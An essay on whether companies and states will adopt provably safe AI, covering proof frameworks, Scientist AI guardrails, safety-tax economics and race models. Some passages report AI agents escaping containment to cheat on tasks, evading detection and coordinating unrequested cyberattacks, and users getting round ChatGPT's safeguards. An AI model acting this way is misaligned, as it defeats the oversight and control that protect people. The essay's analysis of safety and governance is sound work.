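# Will parties refuse provably safe AI, and what happens if they do?

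## What provably safe AI is, and what counts as refusing it

Provably safe AI is AI that comes with a checkable mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety specification, under stated assumptions. Several research groups are working toward such systems, mostly because they doubt that testing alone can rule out rare and catastrophic behaviour in machines more capable than the people who test them. The proof protects people only from the system it covers, not from systems that other companies or governments build without one.

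In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supposed that researchers had already learned to build safe superintelligent AI, and asked "how do we maximize the probability that everyone respects those rules?" He saw no clear way to stop somebody else from building a "potentially rogue" AI, meaning an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Better safety proofs would not solve this problem. A year later, Bengio and sixteen co-authors published a detailed framework for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They granted in passing that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world implements them, but they set the societal half of the problem aside and worked on the technical half.

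### What the proof would cover

The framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Ideally, the guarantee is a proof that anyone can audit.

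Suppose a hospital pump delivers a painkiller, and an AI model reads the patient's monitors and recommends each dose. Nobody can fully explain how the AI picks its doses. The specification is that the pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams in any 60 minutes. In the world model, each turn of the motor releases a known amount, the motor moves only on command, the clock keeps time, and the cartridge holds the drug at its labelled strength. A short program between the AI and the motor adds up the last hour's doses and passes a new one only if it would keep the total at or below 10 milligrams.

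The proof goes by induction. The total starts at zero. Each time the program approves a dose, the new total is at most 10. Between doses the total can only fall, as old doses drop out of the hour. So it never exceeds 10, whatever the AI recommends, and a computer can check every step of the proof. The engineer has proved this without understanding the AI inside the pump, which is a large part of the framework's appeal. Dalrymple and colleagues place requirements only on what the verifier can establish about the core AI's output, not on how developers produce the AI.

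If a nurse loads a double-strength cartridge, the pump can deliver 20 milligrams in an hour. The proof is still correct, but the world model it relies on is wrong. If the patient is a small child, for whom 10 milligrams is far too much, the error is in the specification instead. A pump that never switches on also meets the specification, because nothing in it requires that the patient get any relief.

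Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A pump that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 in a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for the year is about 59%. If ε is one in a billion, it is about 99.95%. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on how accurately the model represents cartridges and nurses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching the running system for signs that the model is wrong, keeping a trustworthy backup ready, and verifying the system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down.

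The pump is also an easy case because its specification is short. Engineers routinely write specifications like this for robots that must avoid collisions, for drones and for some medical device software. Nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who follows it. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, like the dose limit, are at level 3. They also grade world models and verifiers by level, and hold that only the top three of their eleven verifier levels give strong guarantees.

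Their term "guaranteed safe" is a little broader than "provably safe" because it also allows an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, provided the estimate converges on the truth with more computation. Testing alone doesn't qualify. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

### Code that carries its own proof

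The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published the most ambitious version of the idea a year earlier, in *Provably safe systems* (2023). It builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Proof-carrying code is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it satisfies its specification. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, AI systems discover useful algorithms by ordinary machine learning, and people write the specification with AI help. AI systems then write a conventional program that does the job, along with a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof.

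Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a correct checker will reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, however intelligent the AI is. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search may need enormous computing power, but checking a finished proof is quick. The checker for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

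Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify, though they call this view controversial. They want to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They see no reason for the code to perform worse, because they think neural networks are special in how well they learn, and that other kinds of program can run what was learned just as efficiently.

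The second half of the design is provably compliant hardware, meaning chips and machines that run only code that comes with a proof that it meets the required specification. A DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof that the sequence was safe, and a data-centre chip would not load an AI model that lacked a certificate. In one example, a terrorist group wants to release an engineered virus, and these checks would block the plot at the design software, the chips running it, the synthesiser and the drones. Compliant hardware also closes a gap in software proofs, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips they run on.

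The two halves of the design depend on different people to adopt them. Without compliant hardware, a developer can decline to use proof-carrying code. Compliant hardware would move that decision from whoever runs the model to those who make, buy and mandate the chips, so its value for enforcement depends on them.

### Scientist AI

Bengio took another direction in his own research. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI, a predictor trained to report honest probabilities and given no incentive to influence events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents the formal case for it.

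They argue that present training methods produce goals by accident. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives along with it. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which teaches it to have effects on people. LawZero changes both steps. Its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain why an author wrote a text full of scheming instead of copying it. Training also never scores the predictor on what happens in the world after it gives an answer, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not favour one predictor over another because of those effects.

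When a product has to act, separate, auditable code carries out the actions and uses the predictor as a guardrail. The predictor estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause a specified harm, and the code blocks the action if it adds more than a set amount of risk compared with doing nothing.

The central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even from behind this guardrail. The chance is at most C × R. All the predictors that random initialisation could yield are grouped into bands by how far their answers are from the honest ones, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the most that training can multiply that share. As an invented example, if one in a billion predictors in the worst band is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance is at most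 one in a million.

The theorem is simple, but the safety it offers depends mostly on the arguments that R and C are both small. R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated, mutually consistent false answers, and a random predictor will almost never produce such a pattern. C should be small because training contains no signal favoring that pattern. These are plausible arguments about systems that nobody has yet trained at scale, and Bengio and colleagues list them as conditions. They also give requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts, but no algorithm for carrying it out.

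According to LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the case is also limited to one danger, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes, or larger agents that developers build on top of it. The paper also excludes, among other things, malicious prompts and interactions between several predictors. The theorem also leaves open whether the training data hold enough information to recognise a given hazard.

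Scientist AI is provably safe in a looser sense than the pump, because the 2026 theorem is about a training process and does not give the buyer of a particular trained model a certificate to check. Dalrymple and colleagues did, however, count an earlier version of Scientist AI among the central examples of their family of approaches.

LawZero also states that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that claim is about predictions. Many customers want software that acts for them, such as by booking a flight or fixing code. They would be choosing between an ordinary agent and an agent with a Scientist AI guardrail, and the safety case does not cover an agent with the guardrail.

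### What exists in late 2026

Parts of this exist. Engineers have verified aircraft controllers and a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, though Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the kernel took "gargantuan effort". Apple and Intel ship chips with protected areas that guard secret keys, a distant precursor of compliant hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that some components of their plan did not yet exist and that AI could not yet write and verify code unaided at the level they needed. AI systems have since become much better at finding machine-checked proofs, which helps far more with the verifier than with the specification.

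Scientist AI has a formal argument, funding and a schedule. In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini.

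Nobody has built a general-purpose AI model with a proof that it will not cause serious harm, and nobody sells a data-centre chip that runs only code with a safety proof. The AI agents people use have no such proofs. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described some that had in recent months escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

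So no one has yet had the chance to refuse a provably safe general-purpose AI. Any forecast about refusal has to rely on theory, on older safety technologies, and on how the same companies and governments have treated the partial safety measures already available to them.

### The safety tax

The obvious reason to expect refusal is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an equally useful unsafe one. Researchers call this the safety tax or alignment tax. According to the topic guide of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses: getting people to accept the tax, by persuading individuals or helping groups coordinate, and reducing the tax through research.

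Dalrymple and colleagues put their hopes in the second. Thorough testing costs money again for every new model, so developers are always tempted to do less of it. The costs of proof, they argue, fall mostly at the start. Once good specifications and scalable verification tools exist, checking the next model against them should be cheap. If they are right, the first adopters will pay the most, which gives everyone a reason to let someone else go first.

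A single figure for the tax would also hide the different ways in which safe systems can fall behind. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run. It is date-competitive if developers can have it ready as soon as the alternatives, or not much later.

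How much delay, price and capability each matter depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo sketched three possible worlds. In one, the first AI to reach some threshold improves itself so fast that its owners win outright. A project that finishes 100 days behind its rival loses, even if its system costs half as much and is twice as capable. In the second, AI workers fill the economy over several decades. Delay hardly matters there, and price and quality determine which designs spread. In the third, powerful factions spend years outmanoeuvring one another and want the best AI advisers at almost any price. He offered these as illustrations and did not claim they were the most likely futures.

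His examples mostly apply to provably safe designs too. A method that needs ten years of work on specifications could eventually be cheap and capable but still be useless in the first world he describes. A system designed to have little effect on the world might do well in ordinary commerce but badly as an adviser to a head of state, who wants to have an effect. Kokotajlo made that last point about a different safety proposal, but a predictor without goals may have the same problem. He also observed that a small disadvantage is fatal only where competition is extremely intense, so a safe design that costs 5% more could thrive in one market and disappear from another.

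### Reasons for refusing and ways of doing it

Adoption means using a safe design for work that would otherwise go to an unsafe one. Owning, funding or publicly praising a verified system does not count. A holdout is a party that could use a safe design but runs an unsafe one instead. This excludes parties that cannot get a safe design, as well as those that decline one but run no dangerous system in its place, such as a hospital whose staff continue to give painkillers by hand.

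Parties may refuse provably safe AI for different reasons, and addressing one reason does little about another. Rivalry is the most discussed reason. Bengio wrote that companies fighting for market share and armed forces preparing for cyberwar may find that their systems get stronger when given more autonomy. Such a party might gladly use the safe design if its competitors did too.

An overconfident party sees no need for a proof because it believes its system is already safe enough, or that someone will fix the problem in time. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) told researchers that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and had assumed that others would find the fixes before it was too late. A treaty that binds every rival would not change the mind of a party that thinks there is nothing to fix.

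Others may accept the danger but doubt the proof, because they question whether its specification and world model capture that danger. A doctor who has seen what double-strength cartridges do might have this doubt. It can be a sound reason to refuse, and it is the only motive here that better technical work directly addresses.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio separated malice from carelessness when he asked readers to estimate the chance of catastrophe from four probabilities. A is the chance that a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI within ten years. If one could, B is the chance that someone deliberately orders such a system to do something catastrophic, and C is the chance that someone makes it dangerous without meaning to. D is the chance that existing defences hold. The risk is then roughly A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D).

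If B is 10% and C is 50%, figures chosen only for illustration, the middle term is 55%. If every well-meaning developer adopted a safe design and C fell to zero, the term would drop to 10%. Improving the design's price or performance would not lower it further, because the people behind B want the harm and would see a safety proof as a defect.

Refusal can also take several forms, some hard to see from outside. One hospital might openly reject the dose-limited pump. Another might agree to buy it but keep postponing the purchase to the next budget, while its old pumps stay in service. A third might install it for vitamin drips and keep the old pumps for opioids. At a fourth, staff might tire of the alarms and switch the limit off. The third and fourth hospitals would count as adopters in sales figures, although neither has made its most dangerous work any safer.

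AI developers would have the same options. A company could place a Scientist AI guardrail over its customer-service chatbot but leave its internal research agents without one. Or it could install the guardrail everywhere and raise the blocking threshold until it blocked almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues consider even a perfectly honest predictor safe only with an adequate guardrail, and one that blocks almost nothing would hardly qualify. Delay is the hardest of these to judge, because a developer waiting for a better proof and one that never intends to adopt provably safe AI behave alike for a while. Looking at which systems each one runs in the meantime can help distinguish them.

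## The view that self-interest will lead parties to adopt it

The most hopeful view is that governments and companies will adopt safe AI out of self-interest. An uncontrollable system endangers whoever runs it, and a dependable one is worth more to its owner, so parties who understand this should adopt safe AI even without a treaty or much concern for other people. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the plan for proof-carrying AI, has made this argument about states, and some AI companies make a similar one about their customers.

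### The suicide race

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) replies to a strategy that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the entente. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, and turn its lead into military superiority. Tegmark thinks this plan would damage the United States' own interests.

Tegmark expects developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone knows how to control it. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. His argument depends on AGI arriving before the means to control it, whatever the date. If he is right about that order, a state that builds AGI first gains no weapon, because it loses control of its own country to the machine along with everybody else. Tegmark calls this a suicide race because both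 sides lose massively if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

He also thinks states would give up little by staying out. He uses "tool AI" to mean controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, and he believes it can supply almost everything people now hope for from AI, including new medicines and self-driving cars. He says military AI is already tool AI, since commanders don't want to lose control of their technology.

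Finally, states already set safety standards for dangerous products to protect their own citizens, as China does when it tests drugs. Many of these standards are numerical. Tegmark cites a jet-engine failure rate below 0.0001% per hour and a reactor meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. In his view, American AI has no such standards simply because the technology is new and regulators have not caught up.

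From this he derives the tool AI strategy. Each country permits every AI tool that meets its national safety standards, but withholds approval from AGI until the developer can give a quantitative guarantee of control, as it would withhold approval from an untested drug. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would cover development as well as sale. Whoever solves the control problem could then profit greatly. Once the United States and China each had such rules, they would have reason to harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

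Provably safe AI would have an advantage under these rules, because a proof could get a product to market. The safety tax would also matter less at home, since every domestic competitor would have to bear it. But the rules have to come first, and Tegmark's argument from self-interest is about governments, because he does not expect companies to volunteer. He told Euronews (2024) that American companies are in a real arms race with one another, which only national standards can stop.

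Several readers of the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that the term "tool AI" assumes the answer. One wrote that if the term just means AI that people can control, the strategy amounts to advice to build AI safely. Tegmark replied that he had chosen the definition on purpose. The company would have to show that its product meets the standard, as with aircraft and medicines, and a product without a guarantee would stay off the market.

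That works as a legal rule, but it weakens Tegmark's claim that states would give up little. Another reader asked where o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, would fit, since nobody knew how to give a confident numerical guarantee for it. If general-purpose assistants cannot be given such a guarantee, the permitted tools are worth much less than Tegmark supposes, and agents may outcompete them anyway.

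### A threshold for taking the risk

The more dangerous unsafe AI is, the more value a self-interested party will give up for provably safe AI. Suppose a safe system is worth 100 to its owner. An unsafe one is worth 150 unless it causes a catastrophe, in which case the owner gets no benefit and loses 1,000. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the unsafe system is worth 150 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p on average, or 150 − 1,150p. This is more than the safe system's 100 only when p is below 50/1,150, or about 4.3%. A party that thinks the chance is higher should choose the safe system, even if it cares about nobody else.

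In general the threshold is (U − S)/(U + L), where U is the value of the unsafe system, S that of the safe one and L the loss. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Unsafe system attractive below |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Safe system worth 140 | 0.9% |
| Safe system worth 50 | 8.7% |
| Unsafe system worth 110 | 0.9% |
| Unsafe system worth 300 | 15.4% |
| Catastrophe costs 10,000 | 0.5% |
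| Catastrophe costs 100 | 20% |

Improving the safe system from 100 to 140 lowers the threshold fivefold, which is a good argument for research that cuts the safety tax. Making the catastrophe ten times worse lowers it almost ninefold. Tegmark's premises all favor adopting the safe system, since he thinks safe tools are nearly as useful, the loss is enormous and the chance of it is high.

The calculation assumes that the safe system is perfectly safe, but a proof that relies on a faulty world model would not ensure this. If the safe system had a 2% chance of causing the same catastrophe, its average value would fall to 78, and the unsafe one would be attractive at a risk of up to about 6.3%.

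Surveyed experts mostly give odds of catastrophe at which this choice is close or favours safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. A government that accepted the 10% figure would need a prize much larger than 150 to prefer the unsafe system.

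Governments take advice from people who disagree far more widely than that. In a debate published by Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if superintelligence stays unregulated. His opponent Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said 0.01%. Ball later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. But for someone who did believe it, the loss from a catastrophe would have to reach about 500,000, in the example's units, before the safe system looked better. Two officials with these beliefs could therefore want the same things for their country and choose opposite systems.

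Tegmark blames the disagreement on an industry campaign to play down the danger, which he compares to the campaigns for tobacco and leaded gasoline. Even if leaders came to share his alarm, they might not stop developing such AI. One reader of his essay pointed out that a developer may expect to study a dangerous AI safely inside a sealed laboratory. Such a developer would want a copy before its enemies had one, and would race harder the more dangerous it believed the AI to be. To deter the developer, someone would also have to persuade it that the AI could escape.

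### Customers who want obedient software

Companies may also choose safety because it is profitable. Researchers use the term "alignment windfall" for a safety method that soon raises a company's profits, in contrast to an "alignment tax". The best-known example is training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people like. It makes abusive or dangerous replies less common and the product more useful, so companies had good reason to adopt it.

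TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described Anthropic's hope that competing on safety would start a "race to the top" among developers. By December 2025 there was some commercial evidence for this. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that the company had more than 300,000 business customers, and that the number on pace to spend over $100,000 annually had risen sevenfold in a year. A manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it toward Anthropic because they considered the Claude models more secure. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the selling point as whether a model does what the customer asked.

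It is hard to tell how much of this success came from safety. The design company Figma chose Claude for the quality of its code, and Kahn attributed much of Claude's growth to its performance on coding tasks. He also noted that rival models were considerably cheaper, and that customers might stop paying extra as the differences in quality shrank. Amodei said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and makes things harder for itself with its safety work.

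Customers also pay mainly for protection against their own losses. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak account details or invent figures. It has much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because its competitors would get the same benefit free. The safety that customers pay for can also fail to reduce that wider risk. Models trained on human feedback sell very well, yet LawZero partly blames this training for giving models goals that nobody intended. Customers who buy a Scientist AI for its accuracy could also make a catastrophe less likely, if LawZero is right that accuracy and safety do not conflict.

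Similarly, a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay for more than it owns. If the company in the example bore only 100 of the 1,000 loss, it would accept a risk of up to 20%, while a government that bore the full loss would accept at most 4.3%. This is a good reason for Tegmark to address governments.

In the debate, Ball doubted that the big companies would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. He thought they would probably call the government instead. Tegmark agreed that they would not release it knowingly, but compared them to the makers of thalidomide, who would not have released the drug if they had known it caused severe birth defects.

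### The prize for being first

Governments have rivals too, but a rival's recklessness alone does not change the calculation. If another country may cause a catastrophe whatever its neighbour does, both of the neighbour's options are worse, but the threshold stays at 4.3% if the two dangers are independent. The threshold can rise if coming second is worse for the government. If choosing the safe system meant living under a hostile power's control, and a government valued that at −200 instead of 100, it would take the unsafe option at any risk up to about 30%.

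Readers of Tegmark's essay raised this objection repeatedly. One wrote that some leaders would accept a chance of uncontrolled AGI if the alternative was the other side taking over. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a numerical version, although it opposes racing. In its example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A state that puts its own survival first will then build superintelligence, despite the danger to humanity.

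Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that a race would also bring a danger of war and threaten democracy at home, so each state would prefer restraint if it expected restraint from its rival. They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too, so even quite poor verification could be good enough.

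Roussel and colleagues include the size of the prize in a fuller model. Each of two states either races, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or takes full precautions, which the researchers call a pause. A state that pauses can still win, but with worse odds, so pausing is also a fair model of choosing a slower, safe design.

Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two plotted levels. The formulas then imply that each state should pause if its rival does, provided the loss from a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the rival keeps racing, pausing is worthwhile only if the loss would be more than about 8.9 times that value. With a loss of 1,000 and a prize of 150, the ratio is 6.7, so each state would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same.

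The result changes if one state is well ahead. For example, the leader might have an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the loss from a catastrophe is 6.7 times the value of the prize, the leader does better to pause whatever its rival does, and the rival's best response is to pause too, so both pause without an agreement. If the loss is only twice the value of the prize, the leader still pauses, but the rival races to overtake it.

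Tegmark's boldest claim is that the United States and China would each abstain from racing to AGI even without an agreement. He made it when a reader asked whether any evidence about China would make him favour racing. He answered that neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a domestic company to build something that could remove it from power, so each would abstain unilaterally and they would coordinate afterwards. When another reader argued that lasting authoritarian rule was a likelier danger than extinction, Tegmark replied that building AGI without a convincing plan to control it would still be crazy. He said both sides would keep improving controllable tools, and nuclear deterrence would continue to restrain them.

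Roussel and colleagues' model supports him when the leader is far ahead and both governments fear the catastrophe enough. If the two are evenly matched, it supports him only when they fear it very much. The model also assumes that both governments consider catastrophe equally bad, and Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a mutual pause at present. One reader added that, in practice, a country could enforce strict standards on consumer products while its military secretly pursued AGI, so its rival could not treat those standards as proof of restraint.

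The two governments' conduct supports Tegmark only partly, at best. *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a Democracy Now! interview from July 2026, opened with President Trump saying that America led China "by a lot" and that he did not want to restrict AI companies and come in second. A country that far ahead should be the most willing to pause if it fears losing control of AI, but Trump's remarks suggest that he fears losing the race more.

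Tegmark answered that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, and that China has already been stricter with its AI companies, with rules on AI companions and labelling AI-generated content. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise finds that only the US government seems to be promoting the idea of such a race. But rules on companions and labels do not show that the Chinese government would stop a company from building uncontrollable AI. Critics of a pause point to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

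Bengio also appeals to self-interest, but expects it to work through an agreement between countries. He told Transformer (2026) that countries have a rational interest in an agreement because each wants the other to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear weapons. This prediction is more cautious than Tegmark's and better fits the case where two states are evenly matched and neither gains by going first.

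## The view that competition will push it aside

A more pessimistic view is that competition will force developers and states to drop provably safe AI even if they would prefer to use it. On this view, a company that restrains its AI will lose customers to one that doesn't, or reach the next breakthrough too late. One argument is that less restricted AI makes a better product. The other is about strategy, which economists and AI researchers have studied with race models, mathematical games in which rivals choose how much safety to give up for speed as they compete to be first.

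### Why tools turn into agents

The essayist Gwern makes the argument about products in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern uses "tool AI" more narrowly than Tegmark does, to mean a system that only supplies information, such as a forecast or a route, while people decide what to do with it. An agent acts by itself. Tegmark would call a self-driving car a tool as long as people can control it, but to Gwern it is an agent.

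Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI as a safer path, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Gwern replies that customers don't really want advice. Drivers want to arrive, and investors want profits, not advice on trades that last a few microseconds. Unless it is considerably worse in other ways, a product that delivers the result will therefore beat one that only recommends what to do.

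People also slow the work down, and they account for more of the total time as the software improves. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to analyse a loan application and a bank officer takes one minute to approve it. Removing the officer would save 10% of the time. If the program then becomes 100 times faster, the analysis takes 5.4 seconds and the officer accounts for 92% of the total. Removing the officer would now make the whole process 12 times faster. The bank might make that change even if the officer still caught some mistakes.

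Gwern finds this pattern in several fields. High-frequency trading firms can't have many people checking trades, which makes it harder to step in when an algorithm goes wrong. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern sees signs that the remaining oversight was turning into rubber-stamping. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes clicking the wrong square.

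The second half of the argument is that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computing time will learn more from the same resources than one that has to take what it is given. For example, a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system couldn't learn to grip just by studying it, but a robot could learn by trying its best guess, seeing what happens and trying again. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained on the later effects of its recommendations, and the lead researcher called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

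Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool at any task, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares only performance. A buyer may want a tool because it cannot act, and an agent that chooses not to act doesn't offer that assurance.

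Large language models complicate the claim about learning, since they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text they had no part in choosing. Gwern answers that the text is largely a record of people pursuing goals, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate agents. LawZero also worries that models learn to imitate agents this way. Gwern's reading list includes Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

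So far developers have mostly moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about AI and extinction, explains that AI labs are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Gwern concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters, or fear of hackers taking over a whole fleet may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain.

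The argument applies much more strongly to some provably safe designs than to others. The painkiller pump already acts without waiting for a person, because a short program checks each dose almost instantly. Proof-carrying code could likewise run at full speed, so a rival would gain no advantage over it by removing the human. Proof-carrying code would still lose business wherever customers want actions that nobody can prove safe. Scientist AI is more vulnerable to the argument about learning, because its training never scores the predictor on what happens after it answers. A rival that learns from the results of its own actions may become better at work such as running experiments, unless LawZero finds another way to give its predictor equally useful data.

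### When companies underinvest in safety

Many companies sell dangerous products without competing to cut safety as far as possible. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, considered why AI might be different. They start from a standard result in the economics of product safety. If a company and its customers know exactly how risky a product is, and the company pays for all the harm it causes, it will invest the right amount in safety even if it cares only about profit.

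AI companies fall short of this ideal in several ways. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't pay more for a safer one. The companies and their regulators may not be able to measure the risk either, and an overconfident company will do too little about it. Many of the harms fall on people who never bought the product, or would be too large for any company or insurer to cover. There is little regulation, it is hard to design, and companies can move abroad to avoid it. If progress comes in sudden leaps, a company may gain a decisive lead before customers or courts have time to punish it.

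Competition makes these problems worse when being first is worth a lot. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until the winner would gain almost nothing from winning. The companies would then be in about the same positions as if they had all kept their standards, but their products would be more dangerous.

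Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If they are right, competition pushes safety aside only where penalties for unsafe products are weak, and it could do so in AI while those penalties stay weak.

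A proof would let customers judge a model's safety if the specification covered the harms that matter. But it wouldn't make them pay for safety that mostly benefits other people.

Askell and colleagues also list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: trusting each other, gaining a lot if everyone cooperates, losing a lot if nobody does, losing little by cooperating alone, and gaining little by cheating alone. A safe design that is nearly as fast as an unsafe one would improve the last two, because cooperating would delay a company only slightly and cheating would give it only a small head start.

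Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may not be true. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some studies this often outweighs the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't find this plausible but use it as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

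### A race with a known lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which the amount of safety a competitor gives up depends on how close the race is and how much it minds losing.

Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

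Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up gets (1 − e) × s on average. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

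s − D > (1 − e) × s, or equivalently s > D/e.

If D is the leader's lead and e is the level of enmity, the leader can keep its safety as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

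The teams could reach this point in small steps. If e is 1 and both start with full safety, the runner-up can get slightly ahead by cutting its safety to 0.79. The leader responds by cutting its own to 0.98, the runner-up drops to 0.77, and so on until the leader is at 0.2 and the runner-up is at 0.

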